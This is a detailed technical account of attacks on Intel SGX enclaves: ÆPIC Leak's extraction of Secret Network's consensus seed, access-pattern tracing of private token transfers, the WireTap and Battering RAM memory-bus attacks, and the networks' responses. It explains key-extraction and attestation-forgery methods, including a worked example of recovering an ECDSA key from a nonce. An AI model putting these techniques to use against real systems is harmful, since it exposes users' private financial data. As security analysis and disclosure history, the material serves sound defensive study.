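Intel has published a guide to moving from SGX to TDX and to confidential containers, which are packaged applications that run inside protected virtual machines. Antipov reports that enclaves have no universal automatic replacement. Organizations that use SGX to verify one specific piece of software will have to reconsider their design, because a TDX virtual machine also contains an operating system. Services such as Signal, which runs contact discovery on SGX servers, will need a plan for moving off SGX.

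Sealed data make the move harder, because an operator can't copy the files to a TDX server and open them there. The old enclave has to check a quote from the new virtual machine, then unseal the data and send them over an encrypted channel. If its developer never wrote code for this, someone has to release a new version of the enclave first. That version can unseal the data only if the developer had tied the sealing key to their signing key.

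Users also need an update from the developer, because their current software accepts only an SGX quote with a particular measurement and will reject the new service.

Intel has treated server customers more generously than PC owners, giving them several years to move, a migration guide and a named successor to SGX. But they can't maintain SGX themselves, as users of abandoned open-source software can, or pay another company to do it. Only Intel can sign microcode patches and issue the certificates that new machines need.

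A service could reduce this dependence by supporting AMD's SEV-SNP alongside TDX, so that it could keep running if one vendor changed its plans. Its developers would then have to maintain two attestation systems, and if users accepted quotes from either, an attacker could target the weaker one.

### The Gemini Lake key

On March 31, 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted a "global wrapping key" from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel sold these chips for PCs under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names. Each chip stores its own SGX key in encrypted form, and the wrapping key decrypts it. If all Gemini Lake chips share the same wrapping key, as the word "global" suggests, anyone who has it can decrypt the SGX key of any other chip in the family whose encrypted key they can read.

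In its reply, Intel (2026) emphasized that conditions had favored the attack. The researcher had earlier said that he had physical access to his test machines, that they lacked the latest security updates, and that their manufacturer had not write-protected a critical part of the firmware memory. Intel said that researchers were using flaws dating as far back as 2017, which it had already fixed, to put the processor into an internal unlocked state. Only Gemini Lake and its later refresh were affected, and TDX was not. Intel had already ended regular servicing for one of the two chip versions.

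Intel told manufacturers to finish locking their machines before sale and to turn on a feature that controls which firmware versions a machine accepts. It told customers to install all available updates, and recommended the open-source tool CHIPSEC for checking the firmware's configuration. It promised to update its attestation service so that the data for this platform would refer to a security advisory.

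The advice to manufacturers and customers helps a PC owner who worries about a thief. It does much less for a remote party who receives a quote, because the likely forger is the PC's owner, who has physical access, does not want to install updates, and can buy a model that its manufacturer left vulnerable.

Updates may not help the verifier either. If the key that the researcher can now decrypt is the root key from which the chip's DCAP certification keys are derived, anyone who holds it may be able to compute the certification key for any patch level, including the latest. TCB recovery would then fail, and verifiers would have to reject the whole chip family.

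### What a quote from an abandoned chip is worth

A valid quote from a Gemini Lake machine now shows that the signer holds a key that traces back to Intel, but it is weak evidence that the key is still inside the chip or that an enclave ran at all. A verifier that trusted the machine's owner might still accept the quote, but it would learn little more from it than from the owner's own assurance.

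Quotes from before March 2026 are harder to judge. A quote contains no trustworthy date, so someone who extracts a key today can sign a quote and present it as six years old. A verifier who received the quote six years ago and kept a reliable record of its arrival can rule out such backdating. Some doubt remains even then, because the flaws that led to the unlocked state had been public for years and someone else could have exploited them secretly.

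TCB recovery depends on everyone deploying Intel's updates, according to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*. If a researcher finds a new flaw in a chip that Intel no longer services, there may be no update to deploy and no patched machines for a verifier to prefer. A status of "UpToDate" could then mean only that the machine has the last patch Intel made for it.

Intel can still warn verifiers about such a chip. It promised to update the attestation data for Gemini Lake and did not exclude the version it had stopped servicing. But Intel was responding to a public announcement, and a company has less reason to look for flaws in products it no longer supports. A cautious verifier would set its own cutoff and stop accepting a processor when regular servicing ends, although this would turn away some honest people whose machines still work.

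The same question will arise for SGX servers in the 2030s. It matters most for quotes people want to keep as evidence, such as a record of how a company trained an AI model. Anyone who expects to rely on a quote after Intel's support ends should save the certificates, revocation lists and patch data that applied when the machine signed it, and get an independent timestamp for the whole package.

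## Secret Network and the extraction of its master key in 2022

In 2022, the researchers who had studied PowerDVD connected a server with a publicly known SGX flaw to Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep its users' transactions private. The server passed Intel's attestation check, and its enclave received the master key to every private transaction since the network began. The researchers then extracted the key. Secret Network could change the key for later transactions. But anyone could already have copied the earlier ones in encrypted form, and the old key will always decrypt those copies.

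A blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers, called nodes. Some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money under fixed rules. On most blockchains all of this is public, because the nodes check each transaction by repeating the computation. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a result is correct without revealing the inputs, but they take a lot of computing power. Secret Network ran its contracts inside SGX enclaves instead. It launched these contracts in September 2020. Van Schaik and colleagues call it the first blockchain of this kind to reach significant adoption, with a market value of about $150 million by early October 2022. People used it to exchange and lend tokens and to trade digital collectibles with hidden contents, including a collection released by the film director Quentin Tarantino.

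### One seed for every node

Nodes on a private blockchain still have to repeat each other's work, so every enclave must be able to decrypt the same transactions and account balances. Secret Network's designers gave all the enclaves the same secret, the consensus seed. According to Secret Network's documentation, the first node generated the seed inside its enclave as a random 256-bit number and derived the network's other keys from it:

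k_i = HKDF(salt, seed ‖ i)

HKDF is a standard function that turns one secret into several keys. The salt is a public value, which Secret Network's *Overview* identifies as the hash of a Bitcoin block. The node appends a number *i*, from 1 to 4, to the seed. With *i* = 1, the function gives the private key that nodes use when passing the seed to new nodes. With 2 it gives the private key for transactions, with 3 the material for the keys that encrypt the contracts' stored data, and with 4 a key for calls between contracts. Anyone who knows the seed can compute all of these keys.

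To send a private transaction, a user's wallet combines the user's private key *a* with the network's public key *bG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. The enclaves combine the network's private key *b* with the user's public key *aG*. Both get *abG*, from which they derive the key that encrypts the transaction. The user's public key is included in the transaction, so someone who learns *b* can decrypt any transaction on the blockchain, however old.

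The network was therefore only as private as its least secure node. More nodes usually make a blockchain harder to falsify, but on Secret Network each new node also gave an attacker another place to steal the seed from.

Secret's nodes agree on transactions through an ordinary consensus protocol that doesn't use enclaves. Only the 80 nodes with the largest deposits could propose blocks, which at the time of the study required a deposit of at least 38,692 SCRT, the network's coin, worth about $35,100. Somebody who broke SGX could therefore read balances but could not change them or issue new coins. In The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022), Guy Zyskind, chief executive of the network's developer SCRT Labs, said that this was intentional and that Secret relied on SGX only for privacy.

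This decision limited the damage considerably. It was possible because the nodes could repeat every computation, which would be much harder for a long AI training run.

### How a node got the seed

A new node's enclave generated a key pair and put the public key in a quote. The node sent the quote to Intel's Attestation Service and published the service's signed report on the blockchain. Existing nodes checked the report, compared its measurement with their own enclaves', and confirmed that the machine had no known SGX vulnerability. They then encrypted the seed to the new public key and posted the result, which only the new enclave could decrypt. The enclave sealed the seed on disk to avoid repeating attestation after every reboot.

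Block proposers needed a large deposit, but any other node received the seed just for passing attestation. Genkin and Garman put the cost of joining at 1 SCRT, less than a dollar. The developers had allowed this because services such as block explorers, which let people look up transactions, needed to query the encrypted data. *SGXonerated*, in which Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues reviewed four such blockchains, found that Oasis and Phala were more cautious, giving keys only to nodes that were trusted or had money at stake.

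### How ÆPIC Leak works

The researchers' server was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that Borrello, Kogler and colleagues described in *ÆPIC Leak* (2022). Each processor core has an interrupt controller, a component that forwards signals such as the ticks of a timer. The operating system reads the controller's registers at a fixed range of memory addresses. Each register occupies 16 bytes of that range, but Intel defines only the first four bytes and warns against accessing the other twelve.

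On most processors, reading the undefined bytes returns filler values or crashes the machine, but the affected chips returned leftover data. The controller's response apparently passes through a buffer that also carries data between two levels of cache, and the processor overwrote only the bytes needed for the response. The other bytes still held whatever had last passed through the buffer, including decrypted data from enclaves. On their website for the flaw, Borrello and colleagues compare it to a program reading memory that has not been cleared.

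They found it by repeatedly filling a processor's caches and buffers with known values while reading through the whole range of addresses reserved for devices, looking for places where the known values came back. Reading the whole range took three to four hours per machine.

Unlike Foreshadow, ÆPIC Leak needed no timing measurements, because the processor returned the data directly. It also worked on newer chips whose hardware was immune to Foreshadow and its relatives. The attacker could not choose what to read, but could push the contents of enclave pages through the buffer by moving the pages out of protected memory and back in, as in Foreshadow. Only 48 of the 64 bytes in every second cache line leaked, or 37.5% of a page. This was enough for Borrello and colleagues to extract encryption keys, including Intel's attestation keys, within seconds.

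Only the operating system or a hypervisor can read the controller's addresses. Anyone who ran a Secret node on their own hardware had this access because they controlled its operating system. The flaw hardly mattered to most computer owners, and a customer renting a virtual machine couldn't exploit it.

### Joining first and extracting later

ÆPIC Leak affected Secret Network, although its users had some reason to think otherwise. The documentation stated that nodes had to use server hardware, and none of the chips attacked in the original paper met that requirement. Van Schaik and colleagues found that the network also accepted ordinary PCs. Enforcing the requirement would not have been enough, because an HPE server they bought with a Xeon E-2334, a server chip from the Rocket Lake generation, was also vulnerable.

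SGX.Fail divides the attack into a "Prepare" phase and an "Exploit" phase. To prepare, an attacker had to get a vulnerable machine and register it by following the network's public instructions. This took no special knowledge. The researchers registered their server this way, which left a sealed copy of the seed on its disk.

The second phase ran entirely on the attacker's own machine. The researchers had the enclave unseal the seed and paused it just after it had expanded the decryption key into the "round keys" that the AES cipher uses. ÆPIC Leak gave them only parts of these, but each round key is calculated from the one before, so they could fill in the gaps and work back to the original key. They did not know which round they had reconstructed, so they tried each possibility until the sealed file decrypted correctly.

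Two teams completed this phase, at first working independently. One wrote an attack specifically for Secret Network, and the other used an SGX emulator developed for the wider study. They judged that any motivated security expert would eventually have managed it. The researchers also extracted the server's attestation key. They did not test its use on Secret Network, but expected it to let an attacker run a complete node outside SGX and receive the seed there directly.

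An attacker had to register a vulnerable machine before the network stopped accepting them, but could wait years before attempting the harder step of extracting the seed. Some honest operators had also registered vulnerable machines without knowing it. Any of them could later decide to extract the seed, as could a thief who obtained one of the machines.

### What the seed revealed, and how the researchers proved they had it

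With the seed, the researchers could have reconstructed the balances and transfer histories of all the private tokens on the network, including versions of Ether and the dollar-linked coin USDC. Van Schaik and colleagues considered bulk surveillance of people's finances the most worrying use. An attacker could also have read pending trades and placed orders ahead of them. Funds were generally safe, but some collectibles contained secret passwords or keys, and anyone who read those might have been able to steal what they protected.

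The researchers consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and decrypted only their own data on the main network. They read a transfer they had made and recovered the hidden image from a collectible created for the test.

To convince others that they had the seed without publishing it, the researchers signed a message with the private transaction key derived from it. Only someone with that key could have made the signature, and anyone could check it against the network's public key. They could confirm that the public key was the right one by reading it from the first node's attestation quote in the network's public records. For the test network, where nothing valuable was at stake, the researchers opened a website that decrypted any transaction a visitor selected.

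The researchers then discarded the main network's keys. But the signature could not prove that they had done so, so users who believed the seed was still secret were now also trusting them to have deleted every copy.

### Eight weeks with a public exploit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Borrello and colleagues report ÆPIC Leak to Intel |
| August 9, 2022 | The flaw and the code to exploit it become public, and Intel releases microcode |
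| October 1, 2022 | Van Schaik and colleagues confirm that Secret Network is vulnerable and begin disclosure to its developers |
| October 4, 2022 | SCRT Labs stops all new registrations |
| November 2, 2022 | A network upgrade expels vulnerable nodes and readmits machines with unaffected processors |
| November 29, 2022 | Intel carries out TCB recovery for some platforms, and the researchers and SCRT Labs go public |
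| January 2023 | Intel's date for TCB recovery on popular servers and desktops |
| March 7, 2023 | Intel's original deadline for TCB recovery |

SGX.Fail says the flaw was reported on December 5, while Borrello and colleagues, who reported it, give the date as December 8. Intel confirmed the flaw two weeks later.

The eight weeks from August 9 to October 4 were the most dangerous. Anyone could download the exploit, buy a cheap PC with a vulnerable processor, and register it. Secret Network, unlike CyberLink, checked for out-of-date machines, but Intel's service had not yet begun to mark them and still reported machines without the new microcode as trusted.

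Intel's security advisory, *2022.2 IPU* (2022), rated the flaw's severity as medium, 6.0 out of 10. The scoring system rates attacks lower if they require administrator rights. That makes sense for an ordinary PC but understates the danger to an SGX user, whose attacker is assumed to have those rights from the start.

Under Intel's original schedule, unpatched machines would have kept passing attestation for about seven months after publication, leaving Secret Network exposed. Intel moved the cutoff up to November 29 only after the researchers reported what they had done. Although the delay would have suited PowerDVD, Secret Network needed unpatched machines to fail attestation immediately.

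SCRT Labs acted much faster. According to its own statement, it heard about the problem on October 3 and stopped registrations the next day by revoking the access key that nodes used to contact Intel's Attestation Service. New nodes could then no longer obtain a verdict to show to the others. This worked well, but it also meant that one company could close a supposedly decentralized network to new nodes. With DCAP, where nodes can check quotes themselves, the developers would have had to build a way to block registrations into their own software.

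Freezing registration did not deal with machines that already had a verdict from Intel but had not yet received the seed. Each verdict contained a group number for the processor type and microcode version. Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, so it worked with SCRT Labs and the researchers to identify and block the vulnerable groups. SGX.Fail recommends that the network freeze registration automatically as soon as someone publishes a new SGX flaw. Secret Network froze registration of new nodes again in 2025, after a different attack on its test network.

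### Who else might have the seed

SCRT Labs estimated that about 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable. In its public statement, Secret Network (2022) put the figure at less than 5% and added that only about 20 such machines, including the researchers' own, had joined since August 9. It had traced nearly all the others to known participants. The company knew of no malicious use of the flaw, said that funds had never been at risk, and was "confident that no data leakage has occurred".

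These figures come from registration transactions on the blockchain, which an attacker could have avoided. Each existing node's enclave contained the function that encrypts the seed for a new node. Someone who already had a non-vulnerable node could have called this function locally and passed the result to a second, vulnerable machine. The second machine would still have needed a verdict from Intel before October 4, but it would not have appeared on the blockchain. The 4% estimate therefore excludes any attacker who used this method.

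SCRT Labs called such offline attacks theoretically possible but "not plausible here", without explaining why. Its evidence makes widespread, careless attacks unlikely, but it can't rule out a single careful attacker, which would have been enough to expose the master key. Searching the machines for traces would probably not settle the question either, since Borrello and colleagues warn that ÆPIC Leak may leave nothing in ordinary log files.

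SCRT Labs told users that they did not need to do anything, but SGX.Fail urged anyone who cared about privacy to consider what would happen if their past transactions became public. SGX.Fail's advice was better because nobody could show that the seed was still secret.

SCRT Labs could also have obtained the seed without exploiting any flaw. The nodes had sealed it to the developer's signing key rather than to one enclave's measurement, so that updated software could open it. Jean-Louis and colleagues point out that the developers could have signed an enclave that printed the seed and run it on their own node. Other node operators would not have noticed, and the developers could not have proved that they had never done this. Secret Network's *Network level* now lists this among the network's possible attack vectors. Oasis and Phala avoid this risk by sealing to the measurement and having their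 enclaves check that an update has been approved on the blockchain.

### A new seed for new transactions

The November upgrade removed the vulnerable nodes from the network and deleted their secrets, which helped with honest operators. But an attacker could have copied the sealed file beforehand and kept the machine offline with its old microcode. Secret Network could protect against such an attacker only by changing the seed, which its original protocol made difficult.

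Secret Network replaced its consensus seed in version 1.7.1 of its software, according to its *Consensus seed rotation*. When a node upgraded, it sent a quote to a service run by SCRT Labs. The service replied with a random challenge and sent the new seed only after the node produced a second quote containing that challenge. This prevented an attacker from reusing an old quote. The original seed had come from an enclave on the network's first node, but existing nodes depended on SCRT Labs' server for the new one.

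Someone who has only the old seed cannot decrypt data encrypted after the upgrade. Earlier data remained encrypted under the old seed, so nodes still needed both seeds, and new nodes received both. The documentation describes a way to re-encrypt the contracts' stored data but lists it as still in development.

Re-encrypting the current database would not protect the copies that people already have. A blockchain keeps its past transactions so that newcomers can verify them, and anyone may download them. Van Schaik and colleagues therefore concluded that users should assume that all transactions on the chain up to that point were no longer private.

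Messaging apps can limit this kind of loss with forward secrecy, which means using short-lived keys and deleting them. Someone who steals today's keys then can't read last year's messages. Secret Network used a single key for its entire history. If it had changed keys periodically from the start and its nodes had deleted the old ones, each theft would have exposed only one period. But nodes need the old keys to replay old transactions. Van Schaik and colleagues recommend replacing the single master key with several separate keys, which would at least limit how much one theft reveals.

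A person's leaked payment history can become more damaging with time, for example if they later run for office or leave a violent partner, whereas a leaked film matters less to a studio as it ages.

### Tracing transfers without breaking SGX

An attacker could also read private transfers without ÆPIC Leak. Jean-Louis and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how the enclaves worked with the rest of the system and found that an ordinary node could trace payments even if SGX worked perfectly.

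They concentrated on SNIP-20 tokens, the network's main form of private money. The sender of a SNIP-20 transfer is public because they pay a fee in public coins, but the recipient, the amount and all balances are supposed to be secret. Enclaves have little room for data, so each node keeps the balances in an encrypted database outside the enclave. During a transfer, the enclave requests the contract's status, the sender's balance and the recipient's balance, in that order, from the untrusted software.

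The software could not read these entries, but it could see which ones the enclave requested. An account's entry always had the same encrypted name. If the third entry in one transfer later appeared as the second entry in another, the recipient of the first transfer was the public sender of the second. An observer who collected enough of these matches could map who had paid whom. The researchers only had to add a few lines of code to log each request. They tested the idea with transfers between their own accounts on the test network.

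An attacker needed a second weakness to find the amounts. The enclaves did not check whether a transaction was really on the blockchain, or whether the data from the database were current. A node operator could therefore run a transfer privately, as often as they liked, on altered account data. To find an unknown amount *T*, the operator resets the sender's balance to zero by supplying an old or empty entry, pays in a test amount *P*, and runs the transfer, which succeeds only if *P* ≥ *T*. Each trial can halve the range of possible values, so the operator soon finds *T* exactly.

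Account balances leaked in a similar way. The contract stores a balance as a number below 2^128 and returns an error if a payment would push it over the limit. In a simulation that leaves the real ledger unchanged, the operator pays a test amount *P* into the victim's account, whose unknown balance is *B*. The payment fails if *B* + *P* ≥ 2^128, so the operator can find *B* in at most 128 trials by varying *P*. The operator doesn't need to own *P*, since they can inflate their own simulated balance by repeatedly restoring the account they have just emptied.

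The same trick worked on token exchanges. By simulating a pending trade, an operator could learn the worst price the customer would accept, buy just before the trade to push the price up to that point, and sell afterwards at a profit. SiennaSwap and SecretSwap, two exchanges with more than $1 billion each in total trading volume, had advertised protection from this. Each simulation took about 0.4 seconds, which limited how many the operator could run before the next block.

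These weaknesses were easier to exploit than ÆPIC Leak because they did not require a particular processor or control of the physical machine. An attacker could use them from a rented server. Intel could not fix them with a microcode update because SGX was working as intended. About 45,000 senders had made over a million transactions with the most popular SNIP-20 tokens.

SCRT Labs responded by making the enclave check that a transaction is on the blockchain before running it. When Jean-Louis and colleagues published their paper, the enclaves still did not check that database entries were current. To obscure access patterns, the developers updated the token contract so that a transfer can also touch several decoy accounts, which leaves an observer with a group of possible recipients. The protection depends on choosing decoys well, and an attacker can weaken it by creating many accounts and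 ruling them out whenever they appear as decoys. At the time, the researchers calculated that creating 10,000 fake accounts would cost about $53 in fees and let an attacker rule out around 20% of the decoys in a transfer of the network's most widely used token.

Oblivious RAM would be a more complete solution. It shuffles and re-encrypts data so that an observer can't tell which entry a program is accessing. But each access requires reading many entries, a number that grows with the logarithm of the database's size. Oblivious RAM would also complicate simple balance checks, because every read has to change the database. SCRT Labs was interested but saw "no clear path forward".

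Like the change of seed, these fixes did not protect older transfers. Anyone operating a node registered before the fixes could keep running the old software offline and analyze past payments at any time. Jean-Louis and colleagues erased their own node's copy of the key so that they could no longer do this.

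## SGX blockchains after the memory-bus attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers again obtained a Secret Network consensus seed, this time from the test network, using an attack called WireTap. The 2022 attack had relied on a processor flaw that Intel could patch, but WireTap broke the protection of a fully patched server by recording the traffic between the processor and the memory modules. It became public on September 30, together with Battering RAM, another attack on server memory. Both exploited a weakness that Intel had accepted when it brought SGX to large servers.

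### Large memory and repeating ciphertexts

Early SGX chips kept a counter for each block of protected memory. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a TEE design for servers, explains that the processor incremented the counter at every write and mixed it into the encryption, in effect using a new key each time.

The tree of checksums that guarded these counters suited small enclaves. According to *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey of databases that run inside TEEs, the early chips protected at most 128 MB of memory, while the server version that Intel released in 2021 protects up to 512 GB. Johnson and colleagues note that each extra level lets the tree cover eight times as much memory. At that rate, protecting 512 GB would have required four more levels, each adding memory traffic.

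Server SGX instead uses AES-XTS, a standard method whose output depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. The encryption is therefore deterministic, so the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Intel calls the method a "codebook" in its technical paper. The processor encrypts each 64-byte line of memory as four 16-byte blocks, so an observer can compile a separate dictionary of ciphertexts and their values for each block.

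A dictionary works very well on a block that only holds one of a few values, but it is useless against random data, because a 16-byte block has 2^128 possible values and the observer will practically never see the same one twice. The key changes when the machine restarts, so the observer must then start a new dictionary, but an attacker who runs the server can decide when it restarts.

### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a signing key

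Under DCAP, a machine signs its quotes with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret number *k*, the nonce, and publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*. It derives *r* from *k* through elliptic-curve arithmetic that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. Safeheron, a digital-asset security company, gives the standard formula for *s*:

s = k⁻¹(e + d·r) mod n

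Here *d* is the private attestation key, *e* is the hash of the signed message and *n* is a public constant. "Mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts, and *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* under that rule. Anyone who has the quote knows everything in the equation except *k* and *d*, and one equation is not enough to find both. But someone who learns the nonce of a single signature can rearrange it to get the private key:

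d = r⁻¹(s·k − e) mod n

To compute *r*, the signing code works through *k* a few bits at a time, and what it writes to memory at each step depends on those bits. For example, if a toy nonce has three base-4 digits and the code writes them one after another to the same address, an observer might see the ciphertexts 3C, A7, 3C. The repetition alone shows that the first and last digits are equal. If the observer's dictionary for that address lists 3C as 1 and A7 as 3, the digits are 1, 3, 1, so *k* = 1·16 + 3·4 + 1 = 29.

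Let *n* = 61, *e* = 5, *r* = 10 and *s* = 46. Then *s*·*k* − *e* = 1,329, which leaves a remainder of 48 when divided by 61. The inverse of 10 is 55, because 10·55 = 550, which is one more than a multiple of 61. Multiplying 48 by 55 gives 2,640, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 61, so the private key is 17. The calculation is the same for a real nonce, but a real nonce has 256 bits, so the observer has to identify many more ciphertexts.

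The attacker can build the dictionary on the machine itself. The operating system decides which physical page of memory each enclave occupies, and Johnson and colleagues point out that the processor encrypts all enclaves with the same key. In principle, an attacker can therefore run their own enclave on a page, write known values, record the ciphertexts, and then give the same page to the enclave that signs quotes.

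Constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets, does not help here because the values it writes still depend on those secrets. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a thread on the Polkadot forum, quotes the WireTap researchers as saying that they could not decrypt arbitrary memory but could break constant-time cryptographic code.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

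The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built a passive memory interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. They slowed the memory traffic so their equipment could record it. They flushed the processor's caches at chosen moments, because data reaches the memory modules only when it leaves the cache. Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data* (2025) reported that the team extracted the attestation key in under 45 minutes. The server used DDR4 memory and was fully trusted by Intel's standards. Quotes forged with its key passed the checks in Intel's verification library.

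Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its interposer costs about $50 and is active, so it can change which memory location the processor reaches. In 2024, the same researchers had used $10 of equipment to make two addresses lead to one location, in an attack called BadRAM. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including checks when the machine starts. Battering RAM defeats these checks by behaving like an ordinary connector at start-up and redirecting addresses later.

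Johnson and colleagues had relied on a start-up check because they could not add hardware to detect such confusion between protected addresses while the machine was running. The check was a reasonable defense against malicious software, which cannot rewire a memory slot.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 |
| Action on the memory bus | Records traffic | Redirects addresses |
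| Can read | Data with few possible values | Enclave data in general |
| Can alter or replay memory | No | Yes |
| Technologies attacked | SGX | SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 |

Battering RAM is more powerful and cheaper than WireTap. The difference hardly matters for a blockchain, because WireTap extracts an attestation key that lets an attacker forge quotes without attacking the memory again.

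Both attacks require someone to handle the server. KU Leuven quotes Jo Van Bulck, one of the researchers, as saying that "limited physical access" to the motherboard is enough. An attacker could get that access before the server is installed. A participant in the Polkadot discussion suggested that a delivery company's employee could attack processors on their way to a well-known SGX user, and recommended buying processors in random shops and paying cash. The participant was partly joking, but the concern is sound, because an attestation key stolen before installation would keep working afterwards unless the owner replaced it.

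### Forged quotes on four networks

WireTap demonstrated its forged quotes on four blockchain networks, none of which reported that criminals had used the attack. The networks were good targets because their node operators own or rent their machines and can earn money from them. Some networks also let strangers join, and a stranger can buy a server and attach an interposer at home.

The researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a fake enclave that posed as a genuine one. The enclave received the seed, which let them read confidential data. Secret Network said the researchers had assured it that they had taken nothing from the main network. As in 2022, it said funds were not at risk.

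Attackers could also decrypt contract data on Phala, another network for confidential smart contracts. Phala (2025) reported "minimal impact" because a closed group of gatekeepers held the network's master key and no new gatekeeper had joined since the network began. Oasis, an unaffected competitor, wrote that the attacks gave access to encrypted contract data and to cluster keys, which groups of machines share to run contracts. An attacker with a cluster key could read that group's contracts without the master key, so Phala's explanation addresses only part of the concern.

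Crust pays people to store files and uses SGX to check that they are storing them. An operator with a stolen attestation key can run altered code that reports files the operator does not have, and collect rewards for them. This attack breaks integrity and does not require leaking any of the network users' secrets.

Crust responded that the attack was extremely difficult to carry out because it required physical access to a particular kind of server, according to DePIN Hub's *Crust and Phala-Network Security Clarifications* (2025). It added that consensus and redundant copies protected users' tokens and files. But a storage provider already has the server, and large enough rewards could cover the equipment, which costs under $1,000. Redundancy also offers less protection if the forged reports are about the redundant copies. Crust may be right about tokens, but its response does not address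 payment for storage that never took place.

The fourth network, IntegriTEE, kept private balances on SGX machines. Three weeks after the disclosure, it lost access to users' shielded funds because of a hardware failure at its cloud provider, according to the Polkadot news site WagMedia. Affected users had to submit their details and recover their money through a governance vote. In November 2025 the company behind the network announced that it was winding down, citing the hardware failure and problems with adoption, technology and finances. There is no sign that WireTap contributed. Even without an attack, data sealed to a processor can become unreadable if the processor fails and no other machine holds the key.

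### Intel's answer

Intel said that the attacks were outside SGX's threat model, and AMD said the same of SEV-SNP. Neither could have offered much of a repair, because the deterministic encryption is part of the hardware and a microcode update cannot replace it. TCB recovery does not apply, since there is no patched machine for a verifier to prefer, and the status "UpToDate" does not indicate whether a machine has this weakness.

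Schneier objected that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access, and he is clearly right about a network like Secret, where any operator could hold the hardware.

Developers can weaken the attack in software by adding random data to sensitive values. Intel's technical paper discusses this defense and its limits. Adding randomness once only makes the dictionary larger. To improve the protection, a program has to add new randomness at every write, which takes extra memory. Developers can also protect only their own enclaves this way, and WireTap steals the key from Intel's enclave.

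Secret Network said it was looking for ways to harden the enclaves that Intel uses for attestation, and called the task complex and risky. Verifiers would also have to stop accepting quotes from the older enclaves, because an attacker could otherwise keep running those.

### Phala's move to TDX

Phala announced on the day of the disclosure that it was shutting down all its SGX machines and moving to Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. It described TDX as outside WireTap's "demonstrated scope" and as hardened against attacks on the memory bus. TDX was outside that scope on September 30, but the claim of hardening was doubtful because TDX, like SGX, uses AES-XTS without counters, and Intel gives both the same ratings against physical attackers.

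On October 28, the WireTap team and its collaborators published an extension of the attack to DDR5 memory and TDX. Phala's move had answered the problem for four weeks. In a new statement, Phala no longer relied on the choice of chip and said instead that its machines were in professionally run data centers with biometric access controls and video surveillance. It added that attestation shows what is running, but not where it runs or who has physical access to the machine. This described the risk more accurately, but it was a considerable retreat for a network that had used enclaves so that users would not have to trust whoever ran the machines.

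Oasis had avoided the problem because its key managers used the older kind of SGX, whose memory encryption gives a different result each time the same data is encrypted. The network also required approval through governance and used short-lived keys, according to a review of the responses by the blockchain security company Hacken. Intel is ending support for the older chips.

### Secret's allowlist

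Secret Network's changes were more effective because they did not depend on better encryption. Version 1.22 of its software stopped admitting new nodes and limited the network to a list of known machines, so a stranger with a forged quote could no longer join. It also changed the seed again, which protected later transactions in case somebody else had discovered the attack first. As in 2022, the new seed could not protect earlier transactions.

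Even with the list, a node operator who keeps an approved server in their own rack can attach an interposer to it and read from its memory the secrets that the network legitimately gave it. Secret's users therefore have to trust the operators who have physical access to the servers, as well as SCRT Labs, which chose those operators.

Version 1.23 gave others a say in which machines could join. In Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades*, SCRT Labs announced that operators would be able to propose new machines for a governance vote. Machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud could join without a vote, because Azure signs a statement that they are in its data centers. A vote can establish that the community finds an operator respectable, but not what happens in the operator's server room. The Azure rule is stronger on that point, but it makes the network's privacy depend on Microsoft.

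With version 1.24, Secret also blocked servers with Xeon E-22xx and older processors. WireTap does not affect these machines, but Intel had stopped supporting them, so Secret could no longer expect patches for other flaws. Oasis, by contrast, had counted on the kind of memory protection these processors have. In the same release, Secret dropped the requirement that SCRT Labs sign every enclave, after the network had started sealing data to the enclave's measurement. This reduced the power over the seed that SCRT Labs had held since the beginning.

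### Proof of Cloud

Several networks wanted a way to show users that a machine was in a proper data center, which a quote alone cannot do. A DCAP quote comes with an Intel certificate that contains an identifier for the machine. If someone trustworthy publishes a list of the identifiers of machines in guarded buildings, a verifier can reject all others. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can still forge quotes, but they will carry that server's identifier, which is not on the list. This is a real improvement, but it fails if the attacker gets a key from a listed machine, whether through an employee at the data center, during delivery or earlier.

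On October 28, Secret Network announced such a list, called Proof of Cloud, with Phala, Near, Oasis, Nillion and other projects. The members check one another's servers. According to zkVerify (2025), a member that took part, they held their first ceremony at the Devconnect conference, where they used random challenges and live TDX quotes to attest five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb.

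*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the scheme works only at its basic level, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The alliance has planned a level that uses cryptographic evidence from a separate security chip, and another with continuous monitoring, but has deployed neither. At the time of the assessment, outsiders could not query the public register of approved machines. Checking each processor by hand would also be impractical for a large network.

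Witnesses can confirm where a server was on the day of the ceremony. Phala promised that the scheme would detect relocated hardware immediately, but that seems unlikely without continuous monitoring. The witnesses also have an interest in the result, since the member list in iExec's *Proof of Cloud* consists largely of companies that run or build on TEEs and need customers to trust them. They are partly rivals, which gives them some reason to check each other properly, but all would suffer if the list got a bad reputation.

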